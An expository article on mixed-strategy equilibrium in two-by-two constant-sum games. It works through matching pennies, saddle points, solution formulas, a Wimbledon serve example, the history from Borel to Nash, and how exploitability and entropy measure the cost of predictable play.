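# Mixed-strategy equilibrium in two-by-two constant-sum games, and matching pennies as a standard of unpredictable play

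## Matching pennies and the ideas needed to analyse it

Matching pennies is a game for two players with a coin each. Both secretly turn their coins to heads or tails, then show them at the same moment. One player, the matcher, wins a penny from the other, the mismatcher, if the coins agree, and loses a penny to the mismatcher if they differ. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people do, and matching pennies is its simplest example of a contest in which a predictable player loses.

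### The payoffs, and why no pair of definite choices is stable

With stakes of one unit, the game looks like this:

| | Mismatcher plays heads | Mismatcher plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher plays heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Matcher plays tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

A table of this kind is called a payoff matrix. It has a row for each of one player's choices and a column for each of the other's, and each cell lists the row player's payoff followed by the column player's. In matching pennies, one player wins whatever the other loses, so the two payoffs in every cell add up to zero, which makes it a zero-sum game.

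Suppose both players choose heads. The matcher wins, but the mismatcher would have won with tails. If the mismatcher switches to tails, the matcher does better by switching to tails too. The mismatcher then does better by returning to heads. Once that happens, the matcher does better by returning to heads as well, which puts both players back where they began. In each of the four cells, the loser could have won by changing only their own choice.

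A pure strategy is a definite choice of one action, such as heads. A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against a given strategy of the opponent. Against heads, for example, the matcher's best response is heads and the mismatcher's is tails. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other. Matching pennies has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, because in each of the four cells one player would earn more by switching. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter (Osborne, 2004), describes this as the lack of a steady state, since two experienced players could not keep repeating any pair of actions without one of them wanting to change.

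### Mixed strategies and the equilibrium at even odds

Players can also choose at random, using a mixed strategy, or mixture, which assigns a probability to each action. Let *p* be the probability that the matcher plays heads and *q* the probability that the mismatcher does. Pure strategies are the special cases in which these probabilities are 0 or 1.

If the two draw independently, the coins agree with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), the chance of two heads plus the chance of two tails. The matcher's expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. In this game that is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which simplifies to

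(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

The mismatcher's expected payoff is the same number with the sign reversed.

If the mismatcher plays heads half the time, 2*q* − 1 is zero, so the matcher's expected payoff is zero whatever *p* is. Every strategy is then a best response for the matcher, including playing heads half the time. By the same reasoning, if the matcher plays heads half the time, doing the same is a best response for the mismatcher. So it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to choose heads with probability one half, and each player's expected payoff is zero.

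It is also the only equilibrium. Osborne argues that any other probabilities lead to a contradiction. If the mismatcher plays heads less than half the time, the matcher's only best response is to play tails every time. But the mismatcher should then always play heads, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning rules out a bias towards heads, and any bias by the matcher.

In this equilibrium, neither player has a positive reason to play heads and tails with equal probability, since always playing heads would earn just as much on average against an opponent who does so. Both must still play this way for the pair of strategies to be an equilibrium, because any other mixture would give the opponent a reason to change.

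The argument requires few assumptions about what the players want. In games with three or more possible outcomes, a theorist has to know how players feel about risk, such as whether they prefer a sure middling prize to a gamble between a good one and a bad one. Matching pennies has only two outcomes for each player, so, as Osborne points out, we need only assume that each player prefers a higher chance of winning to a lower one. A cautious player and a reckless one therefore face the same problem.

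### Maximin strategies, the value and constant-sum games

A player can also arrive at even odds without guessing what the opponent will do. A maximin strategy is the strategy whose worst-case expected payoff is highest. For the matcher, either pure strategy has a worst case of −1, since the opponent may choose the other side. Playing heads with probability 0.6 is safer, because its worst case, an opponent who always plays tails, gives an average payoff of −0.2 a round. At even odds the worst case is zero, which is higher than for any other mixture.

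The same calculation for the mismatcher shows that playing heads and tails with equal probability holds the matcher's expected payoff to zero. The value of a game is the expected payoff that the row player can guarantee and that the column player can keep the row player from exceeding. In matching pennies both calculations give zero, so the value of the game is zero.

In pure strategies, the matcher can guarantee only −1, and the mismatcher can hold the matcher only to +1. The gap between these numbers is what there is to gain from outguessing the other player, and randomising closes it. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, stress that the value of the game stays the same even if each player knows the other's strategy, meaning the mixture. A mismatcher who learns that the matcher is tossing a fair coin gains nothing, but one who sees how the coin has landed wins every time.

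In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome. A zero-sum game is a constant-sum game whose total is zero. Many versions of matching pennies are not zero-sum. In *Edgar Allan Poe's riddle*, Eliaz and Rubinstein (2011) had pairs of New York University students play 24 rounds of the game. The winner of each round earned 50 cents and the loser earned nothing, so the payoffs added up to 50 cents in every outcome, making the game constant-sum.

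The difference does not affect how anyone should play. Subtracting 25 cents from each player's payoff in every cell leaves the winner with +25 cents and the loser with −25, which is the original matrix in a different unit of money. Because the probabilities in a mixture add up to one, the subtraction lowers the expected payoff of every strategy, pure or mixed, by 25 cents. Any strategy that was better than another is still better by the same margin, so the best responses, equilibria and maximin strategies stay the same. Only the value changes, and adding 25 cents back to the zero-sum game's value of zero gives 25 cents a round for each student.

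### From Poe's schoolboy to Nash

People played the game long before anyone had a theory of it. Poe's detective story *The Purloined Letter*, first published in September 1844, describes a schoolboys' version called "even and odd". One boy hides some marbles in his hand and another guesses whether the number is even or odd, winning a marble if he is right and losing one if he is wrong. The guesser is thus the matcher. A boy of about eight wins all the marbles in the school by judging how clever his opponents are. When a simpleton has just won with an even number, the boy expects him to switch to odd, so he guesses odd. He expects a slightly cleverer opponent to think of switching, decide that this is too obvious and stay with even, so he guesses even.

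The boy's method of staying exactly one step ahead works only as long as he judges the step correctly. An opponent who reasoned one step further would switch after all, and this reasoning has no natural stopping point. According to the theory, the opponent can avoid the contest by tossing a coin to choose even or odd. The boy will then be right half the time, however well he judges character.

The French mathematician Émile Borel made the first attempt at a general mathematical theory of such games, in a series of notes from 1921 to 1927. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) traces his progress. Borel considered symmetric games, in which the two players are in identical positions, as in rock, paper, scissors. Matching pennies is not symmetric, because its players have different roles. He introduced mixed strategies and asked whether a player could always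 find a mixture that gave an even chance of winning against anything the opponent did. In 1921 he showed that such a mixture always exists when there are three pure strategies, but he expected this to fail in general. Two years later he had extended the result to five strategies and thought it probably held for seven, though he still expected it to fail for larger numbers. By 1926 he considered the question open.

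Historians disagree about why Borel expected a negative answer. Luca Dell'Aglio has argued that Borel thought of mixed strategies psychologically and assumed that the better observer of the opponent would keep an advantage, which is more or less the view of Poe's schoolboy. Kjeldsen is not persuaded, because in the cases Borel worked out, he was looking for a mixture that protects a player whatever the opponent does, and psychological insight gives the opponent no advantage against such a mixture. In her view, the important difference between Borel and his successor is that Borel examined one player's choice at a time, whereas his successor examined both together.

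The Hungarian-born mathematician John von Neumann presented his results on parlour games to a seminar in Göttingen in December 1926 and published them in German as *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928). He treated a two-person game as a contest over a number that one player tries to raise and the other to lower. When no pair of pure strategies solved the game, he let each player choose probabilities and draw a move at random, as if from an urn of numbered slips in those proportions. His minimax theorem states that in every two-person zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies, the highest average payoff that one player can guarantee by mixing equals the lowest to which the other can hold that player. Every such game therefore has a value. For games with only two choices per player, a little algebra is enough to prove this.

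In 1953 the mathematician Maurice Fréchet had Borel's notes translated into English and presented Borel as the real initiator of game theory. Von Neumann was angry. He granted that Borel had been first with mixed strategies, but replied, as Kjeldsen quotes him, that "there could be no theory of games on these bases without that theorem" [the minimax theorem]. He had a point, because a mixture that protects its user is much less interesting if it exists only in some games, and Borel had suspected that this was the case.

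The minimax theorem covers two players with opposed interests. The American mathematician John Nash removed both restrictions in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), which allows any finite number of players, each with finitely many pure strategies and any payoffs. One combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. In matching pennies, writing the matcher's choice first, heads–tails counters heads–heads, tails–tails counters heads–tails, and the cycle continues through all four pure combinations. An equilibrium point is a combination that counters itself, as the pair of even-odds mixtures does. Nash used a fixed-point theorem to prove that every such game has at least one equilibrium point. He added that in the two-person zero-sum case the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent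 to von Neumann's theorem, and that if such a game has several equilibria, they all give the players the same expected payoffs. That is why, in matching pennies, playing safe and playing a best response to a safe opponent give the same expected payoff. In games where the players' interests partly coincide, the two payoffs can differ.

### Playing more than one round

The analysis so far concerns a single round, but Poe's schoolboys played many, and so do the subjects of nearly every experiment. Over many rounds with the same opponent, each player can search the earlier rounds for a pattern.

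Suppose that after some run of play the matcher is more likely to choose heads than tails. A mismatcher who knows this can choose tails in that round and toss a coin in all the others. The mismatcher's expected payoff is then positive in that round and zero in the others, so the matcher's plan no longer guarantees the value of the game. The same argument applies to any departure from even odds after any run of play. The equilibrium of the repeated game is therefore the one-round equilibrium played afresh each time. Eliaz and Rubinstein report that Shachat and Wooders proved this in 2001, even for players who are not risk-neutral.

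Osborne notes that the equilibrium can also describe a large population in which nobody randomises. Half the people always play heads, half always play tails, and chance decides who meets whom. This works among strangers who meet once, but here the opponent stays the same, so a player who always chooses heads will soon lose every round.

Equilibrium play in repeated matching pennies has two requirements. Each player must choose heads with probability one half, and the choices must be serially independent, meaning that this probability stays the same whatever happened in earlier rounds, including both players' past choices and who won. A player can meet either requirement and fail the other. Strictly alternating heads and tails gives the right proportions, but an opponent can predict every choice by the third or fourth round. Tosses of a bent coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time are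 independent, but a player who relies on them loses to anyone who notices the bias.

Researchers who check only one of the two can reach the wrong conclusion. Eliaz and Rubinstein cite a well-known example, Barry O'Neill's 1987 experiment with a repeated four-action zero-sum game. O'Neill concluded that his subjects had confirmed the equilibrium prediction. Three years later, Brown and Rosenthal re-examined individual players' choices and found that these were significantly correlated with earlier play.

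## How to solve a two-by-two constant-sum game

A short calculation solves every constant-sum game with two players and two actions each. It needs only the row player's payoffs, because the column player receives the fixed total minus the row player's payoff. Newcomers can guess the equilibrium of matching pennies from its symmetry, but they usually guess wrong if one prize changes.

| | Left | Right |
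|---|---|---|
| Top | *a* | *b* |
| Bottom | *c* | *d* |

The row player wants the number to be high and the column player wants it to be low.

### Checking for a saddle point

The first step is to look for a saddle point, because a game that has one needs no randomising. A saddle point is an entry that is the lowest in its row and the highest in its column, counting ties. Neither player gains by switching away from it, since the column player would move to an entry at least as high and the row player to one at least as low. The entry is also the value of the game, because the row player gets at least this much by choosing that row, and the column player concedes no more than this by choosing that column.

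A chapter on game theory from De Anza College gives a way of checking by hand. Put an asterisk next to the lowest entry in each row and a box around the highest entry in each column. Any cell with both marks is a saddle point. Karlin and Peres use this example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 3 |
| Bottom | 1 | 0 |

The asterisks mark 2 and 0 and the boxes mark 2 and 3, so the top left cell is a saddle point and the value is 2. The row player gains nothing from secrecy here, because the top row gives a higher payoff in either column.

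In every two-by-two game with a saddle point, one player has an action that is at least as good as their other action whatever the opponent does. Suppose the saddle point is *a*, so that *a* is no higher than *b* and no lower than *c*. If *b* is at least as high as *d*, the top row is at least as good as the bottom row in both columns. If *b* is lower than *d*, then *c* ≤ *a* ≤ *b* < *d*. The left entry is no higher than the right entry in either row, so the column player can safely choose left every time. The same argument works for the other three cells.

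There is no saddle point exactly when *a* and *d* both exceed *b* and *c*, or both fall below them. Suppose a matrix has no saddle point and *a* is greater than *b*. Then *b* is the lowest entry in its row, so it cannot also be the highest in its column, and *d* must be greater than *b*. That makes *d* the highest in its column, so it cannot be the lowest in its row, and *c* must be less than *d*. Now *c* is the lowest in its row, so *a* must be greater than *c*. So *a* and *d* both exceed *b* and *c*. If *a* is less than *b*, the same reasoning shows that *a* and *d* both fall below *b* and *c*. If *a* equals *b*, both are the lowest in their row, so either one that is also the highest in its column is a saddle point. If neither is, *c* and *d* are both larger, and the lower of them is a saddle point.

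Conversely, when *a* and *d* exceed *b* and *c*, the lowest entries in the two rows are *b* and *c*, and each has a higher entry in its column. The same argument works when *b* and *c* exceed *a* and *d*. The proof cycles through the four cells, as players of matching pennies do when they take turns switching to escape a loss.

### Making the other player indifferent

If the game has no saddle point, both players must mix in equilibrium. If one player used a pure strategy, the opponent would have a single best response, also pure, and two pure strategies in equilibrium would make a saddle point. A player is willing to mix only if both actions earn the same on average, since otherwise the player would use only the better one.

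This condition ties each player's mixture to the opponent's payoffs. Let *p* be the probability that the row player chooses top. If the column player chooses left, the row player expects *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*. If the column player chooses right, the row player expects *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d*. The column player is indifferent when these are equal, which rearranges to

*p*(*a* − *b*) = (1 − *p*)(*d* − *c*).

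Let *D* = *a* − *b* − *c* + *d*. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*d* − *c*)/*D*.

Now let *q* be the probability that the column player chooses left. The row player expects *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* from top and *qc* + (1 − *q*)*d* from bottom. Setting these equal gives

*q* = (*d* − *b*)/*D*.

Putting *p* back into either of the first two expressions gives the value of the game:

*v* = (*ad* − *bc*)/*D*.

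When there is no saddle point, *p* and *q* are always valid probabilities. *D* is the sum of *a* − *b* and *d* − *c*, which are either both positive or both negative, so *D* is not zero and *p* is strictly between 0 and 1. *D* is also the sum of *a* − *c* and *d* − *b*, so the same reasoning applies to *q*.

In matching pennies, *a* and *d* are 1 and *b* and *c* are −1. *D* is therefore 4, *p* and *q* are both 2/4, or one half, and the value is (1 − 1)/4 = 0. For the New York University students, whose prizes were 50 cents or nothing, *p* and *q* are again one half, and the value is 25 cents.

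Memorial University's *Introduction to Game Theory (II)* gives a shortcut that can be done mentally. The row player finds the absolute difference between the two entries in each row, then swaps the two results. The swapped numbers, called oddments, are the odds at which the row player should choose top and bottom. The column player's odds are found the same way, using the differences within the columns.

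Both the formulas and the shortcut give wrong answers when there is a saddle point, and those answers can look plausible. In the game with entries 2, 3, 1 and 0, *D* is −2 and the formula for *p* gives one half. A row player who relied on that value would choose top and bottom with equal probability and average 1.5 a round, half a unit less than the top row guarantees. The formula for *q* gives 3/2, which is not a probability. Calculating both numbers exposes the mistake, because *p* and *q* can both lie strictly between 0 and 1 only if there is no saddle point. The textbook appendix *Solution Methods for Matrix Games* therefore restricts its theorem on the formulas to games without pure optimal strategies.

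### A tennis serve as a worked example

Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, model a point in tennis as a game of this kind. The server aims at the receiver's left or right. At the same moment the receiver guesses the direction and leans towards one side, or "overplays" it. Each entry is the probability that the server eventually wins the point, however many strokes that takes:

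| | Receiver overplays left | Receiver overplays right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve left | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Serve right | 0.73 | 0.49 |

One player must win the point, so the two players' probabilities of winning it add up to one and the game is constant-sum. Walker and Wooders chose hypothetical numbers to resemble their data from ten professional matches.

The lowest entries in the rows are 0.58 and 0.49, and the highest in the columns are 0.73 and 0.79. No entry is in both lists, so there is no saddle point. *D* is 0.58 − 0.79 − 0.73 + 0.49 = −0.45. The server should serve left with probability (0.49 − 0.73)/(−0.45), which is 8/15 or about 53 per cent. The receiver should overplay left with probability (0.49 − 0.79)/(−0.45), which is 2/3. The value is (0.2842 − 0.5767)/(−0.45) = 0.65.

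The answer is easy to check. If the receiver overplays left two-thirds of the time, both serves win with the same probability. A serve to the left wins with probability (2/3)(0.58) + (1/3)(0.79) = 0.65, and a serve to the right with probability (2/3)(0.73) + (1/3)(0.49) = 0.65. If the receiver overplayed each side equally often, a serve to the left would win with probability 0.685 and a serve to the right with probability 0.61, so the server would do best to serve left every time.

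In this example, the left serve wins more points than the right serve both when the receiver guesses correctly (58 per cent against 49) and when the receiver guesses wrongly (79 per cent against 73). Yet the server serves left only slightly more than half the time. Most of the adjustment comes from the receiver, who removes the left serve's advantage by covering the left twice as often as the right.

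A common mistake is to equate one's own payoffs to find one's own mixture. A server who does this sets the winning probabilities of the two serves equal, gets 2/3, and concludes that two-thirds of serves should go left. But 2/3 is the probability with which the receiver should overplay left. If the server uses it, a receiver who always overplays left can reduce the server's chance of winning to (2/3)(0.58) + (1/3)(0.73) = 0.63, which is 0.02 below the value of the game. Someone who has practised only on matching pennies may never notice the error, because *p* and *q* are the same whenever *b* equals *c*.

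### Why there is only one equilibrium

The indifference conditions show what an equilibrium must look like if both players mix. A single expression for the expected payoff settles whether anything else is possible. Write *p*\* and *q*\* for the probabilities that the formulas give. For any *p* and *q* the players might use, the row player's expected payoff is

*v* + *D*(*p* − *p*\*)(*q* − *q*\*).

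Multiplying this out gives the average of the four entries, weighted by their probabilities. For matching pennies, where *v* is 0 and *D* is 4, the expression reduces to (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

If either player uses the equilibrium mixture, one of the brackets is zero and the expected payoff is *v*, whatever the other player does. Each mixture is then a best response to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium.

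Now suppose there were another equilibrium, in which *q* differed from *q*\*. The expected payoff would then rise or fall steadily with *p*, so the row player's only best response would be pure, with *p* equal to 0 or 1. Since *p*\* lies strictly between 0 and 1, *p* would differ from *p*\*, so the first bracket would not be zero and the column player's only best response would also be pure. But an equilibrium in pure strategies is a saddle point, and the game has none. So *q* must equal *q*\*, and by the same argument with the players exchanged, *p* must equal *p*\*.

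In *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, Raghavan proves a version of this for matrices of any size. If every optimal strategy for each player gives every action a positive probability, then the two players have the same number of actions and each has exactly one optimal strategy. The value is the determinant of the matrix divided by the sum of its cofactors, which are the signed determinants of the matrices left after deleting one row and one column. In the two-by-two case, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the cofactors are *d*, −*c*, −*b* and *a*. Their sum is *D*, so the general formula becomes the one above.

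### The minimax theorem from two crossing lines

For two-by-two games, a graph is enough to prove von Neumann's minimax theorem, that every such game has a value. Put *p* on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and the row player's expected payoff on the vertical axis. Each of the column player's actions then gives a straight line. In the tennis game the lines pass through these points:

| Probability of serving left | Server's chance if receiver overplays left | Server's chance if receiver overplays right | Worse of the two |
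|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.730 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| 1/4 | 0.693 | 0.565 | 0.565 |
| 1/2 | 0.655 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| 8/15 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| 3/4 | 0.618 | 0.715 | 0.618 |
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.790 | 0.580 |

One line falls from left to right and the other rises. At each value of *p*, the server's worst case is the lower of the two lines, so it rises to a peak where the lines cross and then falls. The value of *p* at that peak is the server's maximin strategy, which guarantees a 65 per cent chance of winning.

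The receiver can hold the server to the same figure. When the receiver mixes, the server's payoff is a weighted average of the two lines. This average is also a straight line, and it passes through the crossing point for any weights. Since one line falls and the other rises, some weights make the average level. In the tennis game, the falling line drops by 0.15 from end to end and the rising line climbs by 0.30, so the receiver needs to put twice as much weight on the falling line. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the server's average payoff is 0.65 whatever the server does.

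The same argument works for any two-by-two game without a saddle point. The line for the left column runs from *c* to *a*, and the line for the right column runs from *d* to *b*. Because *a* and *d* are both above *b* and *c*, or both below them, one line rises, the other falls, and the line that starts lower ends higher. They therefore cross at some *p* strictly between 0 and 1. The row player can guarantee the payoff at the crossing, and the column player can mix the columns so that the row player's expected payoff equals that amount for every *p*. If there is a saddle point, the row player can guarantee its entry by playing its row, and the column player can hold the row player to the same amount by playing its column. Every two-by-two constant-sum game therefore has a value.

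The proof also solves an exercise from Karlin and Peres, which is to show that every two-by-two game has a pair of optimal strategies that are either both pure or both fully mixed, meaning that they use every action. They add that this can fail when each player has three actions. Suppose matching pennies had a third action, and a player who chose it paid the opponent two pennies unless both players chose it. Both players would still toss a coin between heads and tails and never use the third action, so their strategies would be neither pure nor fully mixed.

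### Larger games

The minimax theorem holds for any finite number of actions, but finding the value *v* and the optimal mixtures of a larger game generally takes a linear programme, which makes a quantity as large or small as possible under linear constraints. The row player chooses the probabilities of the rows to make *v* as large as possible, subject to the average payoff in each column being at least *v*. The column player chooses the probabilities of the columns to make the largest average payoff in any row as small as possible. Each player's probabilities must be non-negative and add up to one. The two programmes are duals of each other, and the duality theorem of linear programming says that they have the same best value. Raghavan shows that the duality theorem and the minimax theorem each imply the other. A computer can solve the programmes with a standard method such as the simplex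 algorithm. A player can also approach the value by repeatedly adjusting to what the opponent has done so far.

In Raghavan's opening example, one player picks a card numbered 1, 2 or 3, and the other guesses it, hearing "high" or "low" after each wrong guess. The guesser pays one unit for every guess made. The guesser has five sensible plans, so the matrix has three rows and five columns, and it has no saddle point. The player with the cards should pick 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. The guesser should start with 2 three-fifths of the time. Otherwise the guesser should start with 1 or 3, equally often, and after a wrong guess try the card at the other end before the middle one. The value is 9/5, and a guesser using either of the two remaining plans would pay 2 on average against the best choice of cards. A solver therefore has to find out which actions the players use before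 equating payoffs, which in a two-by-two game can be done by checking for a saddle point.

### What happens when a prize changes

Return to matching pennies and raise the matcher's prize for two heads from 1 to 3, with the mismatcher paying the extra. The game is still zero-sum, and the matcher's payoffs are

| | Mismatcher plays heads | Mismatcher plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher plays heads | 3 | −1 |
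| Matcher plays tails | −1 | 1 |

The game has no saddle point, and *D* is 6. The formulas give *p* = 2/6 and *q* = 2/6, so both players choose heads with probability 1/3, and the value is (3 − 1)/6 = 1/3. The matcher plays heads less often than tails, even though matching on heads wins a bigger prize.

The matcher should play heads less often because the mismatcher can now lose three pennies on heads but only one on tails. If the matcher kept playing heads half the time, the mismatcher would lose a penny a round on average by playing heads and break even by playing tails. The mismatcher would therefore always play tails, and the matcher would never win by playing heads. To have any chance of winning three pennies, the matcher must play heads rarely enough that the mismatcher is willing to play it too. If the matcher plays heads a third of the time, the mismatcher loses a third of a penny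 a round on average with either side of the coin.

The mismatcher plays heads less often for a more obvious reason. At even odds, the matcher would average one penny from heads and nothing from tails, and so would always choose heads. When the mismatcher plays heads only a third of the time, the matcher averages a third of a penny from either choice. Both players show heads in only one round in nine and tails in four rounds in nine, so the matcher gains as much from the mismatcher avoiding heads as from collecting the prize for two heads.

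With a prize of *x* in place of 3, both players choose heads with probability 2/(*x* + 3), and the value is (*x* − 1)/(*x* + 3). With a prize of 9, they choose heads one time in six and the value is 2/3. With a prize of 97, they choose heads one time in fifty and the value is 0.96. The value never reaches 1, however large the prize, because the mismatcher can lose at most one penny a round by always playing tails.

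A betting game that Karlin and Peres call Pick-a-Hand shows the same pattern with no losses for the guesser. A hider puts either one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right, and a chooser picks a hand and keeps its contents. The entries are 1, 0, 0 and 2, so *D* is 3. The chooser and the hider should each use the two-coin hand only a third of the time. The value is 2/3 of a coin, which is the most the chooser should pay to play.

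The result is different if only the matcher's prize goes up. Suppose someone outside the game pays the extra two pennies when both coins show heads, so that the mismatcher still loses only one. Writing the matcher's payoff first, the game becomes

| | Mismatcher plays heads | Mismatcher plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher plays heads | 3, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Matcher plays tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The payoffs add up to 2 in one cell and to 0 in the others, so this is no longer a constant-sum game. The formulas for a single matrix no longer apply directly, but the indifference conditions still do, as long as each player's mixture is calculated from the opponent's payoffs. The mismatcher has the same payoffs as in ordinary matching pennies and is indifferent only when the matcher plays heads half the time, so the matcher's mixture is still even. The matcher has the same payoffs as in the previous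 example, so the mismatcher must still play heads one time in three. Raising only one player's prize therefore changes the opponent's mixture but not that player's own. Experimenters have tested this prediction by giving players unequal prizes.

Once the game stops being constant-sum, a player's maximin strategy, which guarantees the highest average payoff, can also differ from the equilibrium strategy. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, note that the two coincide in two-player constant-sum games. In this game, the matcher's maximin strategy is to play heads one time in three, which guarantees an average of a third of a penny a round. In equilibrium the matcher plays heads half the time and also averages a third of a penny, but without a guarantee, because a mismatcher who switched to tails every time would bring the average down to zero. A person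 who plays heads one time in three may therefore be departing from equilibrium and still be acting sensibly.

### Ties and multiple equilibria

The proof of uniqueness relied on the absence of a saddle point. Games with one can have many equilibria when two entries are equal, as in this example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row gives the row player 1 for certain, while the top row gives 2 if the column player chooses left and 0 otherwise. The bottom right cell is a saddle point, because it ties for the lowest entry in its row and is the highest in its column. In equilibrium, the row player chooses the bottom row, and the column player chooses left with any probability *q* from 0 to one half, which keeps the top row's average payoff, 2*q*, from exceeding 1. There are infinitely many equilibria, all with a value of 1.

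The formulas give *p* = 0, *q* = 1/2 and *v* = 1 here. This is an equilibrium and the value is correct, so the solver has no sign that the column player has other equilibrium strategies. A researcher who compared the column player's choices only with one half would wrongly count someone who chose left a fifth of the time as evidence against the theory.

Karlin and Peres prove that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium of a zero-sum game exactly when each strategy is optimal on its own. Any equilibrium strategy of one player therefore forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other, so having several equilibria doesn't create a coordination problem, unlike in some games where interests partly coincide. For a test of behaviour, though, a single prediction is much better. Walker and Wooders assume strict inequalities between the payoffs in their tennis game, which rule out ties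 and saddle points and leave one equilibrium mixture for each player.

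## Why even odds are the least predictable choice, and what a bias costs

Even odds are the only equilibrium mixture in ordinary matching pennies, and an opponent can exploit any other. Suppose a player chooses heads with probability *p*, independently in every round, and the opponent knows *p*. The opponent does best by always guessing the more likely side, which is right with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*). If the player chooses heads 60 per cent of the time, an opponent who always guesses heads is right in 60 per cent of rounds. An opponent who guesses heads in only 60 per cent of rounds is right 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

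### The price of a bias

The opponent wins one unit for each right guess and loses one for each wrong guess, so the average gain is the larger probability minus the smaller, or |2*p* − 1|, where the bars mean the sign is ignored. At 60 per cent heads, the player loses 0.2 of the stake per round on average. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, use the same calculation to find what an opponent can earn over many rounds.

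Game theorists call this quantity exploitability, which Li and Huang (2026) define in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* as the amount a best-responding opponent wins above the game's value to that opponent. In matching pennies the value is zero, so the exploitability of a mixture is |2*p* − 1|. It is zero only at even odds, the only maximin strategy. For the New York University students, who played for 50 cents or nothing, playing one side 60 per cent of the time would have cut average earnings against a best-responding opponent from 25 cents a round to 20.

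The formula gives the worst-case loss. On average, a biased player breaks even against an opponent who tosses a coin, and wins money from one who guesses the wrong way. The bias costs the player money only when an opponent notices it and acts on it.

### Entropy, and how it can mislead

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, introduced another measure of unpredictability, entropy, for the study of messages. An outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise. That is zero for a certainty, one bit for an even chance and two bits for a chance of one in four. Entropy is the average surprise. For a choice between heads and tails it is

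*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

with *H* equal to zero when *p* is 0 or 1. The slope of this curve is log₂((1 − *p*)/*p*), which is positive when *p* is below one half, zero at one half and negative above it. Entropy therefore peaks at even odds, where it is exactly one bit.

| Probability of the likelier side | Opponent's best success rate | Loss per round | Entropy in bits |
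|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.55 | 55% | 0.10 | 0.993 |
| 0.60 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.971 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 0.40 | 0.881 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.722 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.469 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

Even odds are the least predictable choice by both measures, but the measures differ on how bad a small bias is. At 60 per cent heads, the entropy is still 97 per cent of the maximum, but the player loses a fifth of the stake in an average round, or 20 pennies in a hundred rounds.

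The disagreement arises because the entropy curve is flat at its peak, whereas the loss rises in proportion to the bias from the start. Near even odds, the shortfall in entropy is about 0.72 times the square of the loss. A player with 99 per cent of the maximum entropy can therefore still lose nearly 0.12 per round.

The loss is never smaller than the shortfall in entropy. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015) prove this in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* by comparing the loss, 2*p* − 1, with the shortfall, 1 − *H*(*p*), for *p* between one half and 1. The two are equal at both ends of that range. In between, the loss follows a straight line and the shortfall follows a curve below it. At 60 per cent heads, the loss is about seven times the shortfall.

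### Patterns in a sequence

A player can also be predictable while choosing heads and tails equally often. Suppose someone tosses a coin for the first choice and then switches sides 60 per cent of the time. In the long run half the choices are heads, so the entropy calculated from the overall frequencies is a full bit. But an opponent who always expects a switch is right 60 per cent of the time, and the player loses 0.2 per round, the same as a player who chooses heads 60 per cent of the time.

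Conditional entropy can register such a pattern. It is the average entropy of the next choice given each possible past, weighted by how often that past occurs. For the habitual switcher, it is 0.971 bits, because the next choice has that entropy after either heads or tails. For a player who strictly alternates, it is zero. Conditional entropy can never exceed the entropy of the totals, since knowing the past cannot make the next choice more uncertain on average.

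If the player's choice has a conditional entropy of *h* bits given everything the opponent can observe, the opponent's best success rate is at least 1 − *h*/2. This follows from applying the inequality of Hubáček and his co-authors to each possible history and averaging. The rate is at most the probability, between one half and 1, that has an entropy of *h*. With 0.971 bits, the best success rate is between 51.5 and 60 per cent, so the player loses between 0.03 and 0.2 per round on average.

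The loss within that range depends on how the player spreads the predictability across rounds. The habitual switcher, who is slightly predictable in every round, is at the high end. A player who tosses a fair coin in 97 out of 100 rounds and makes a choice known in advance in the other three has almost the same conditional entropy, but loses only those three rounds.

Budinich and Fortnow apply similar reasoning to a player with a limited supply of coin tosses. Equilibrium play over *n* rounds needs *n* tosses, each worth one bit. If the player has only 90 tosses for a hundred rounds, the opponent can average at least 0.1 per round. The opponent lists every sequence of choices that the 90 tosses could produce, bets each round on the side that comes next in most of the remaining sequences, and then strikes out those that the player's choice rules out. In each round, the opponent's expected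 winnings plus the expected information gained, in bits, come to at least one. Over a hundred rounds the total is at least 100. The opponent can learn at most 90 bits from the tosses, so the expected winnings are at least 10. Hubáček and colleagues extend the result from players short of coin tosses to any strategy with too little entropy.

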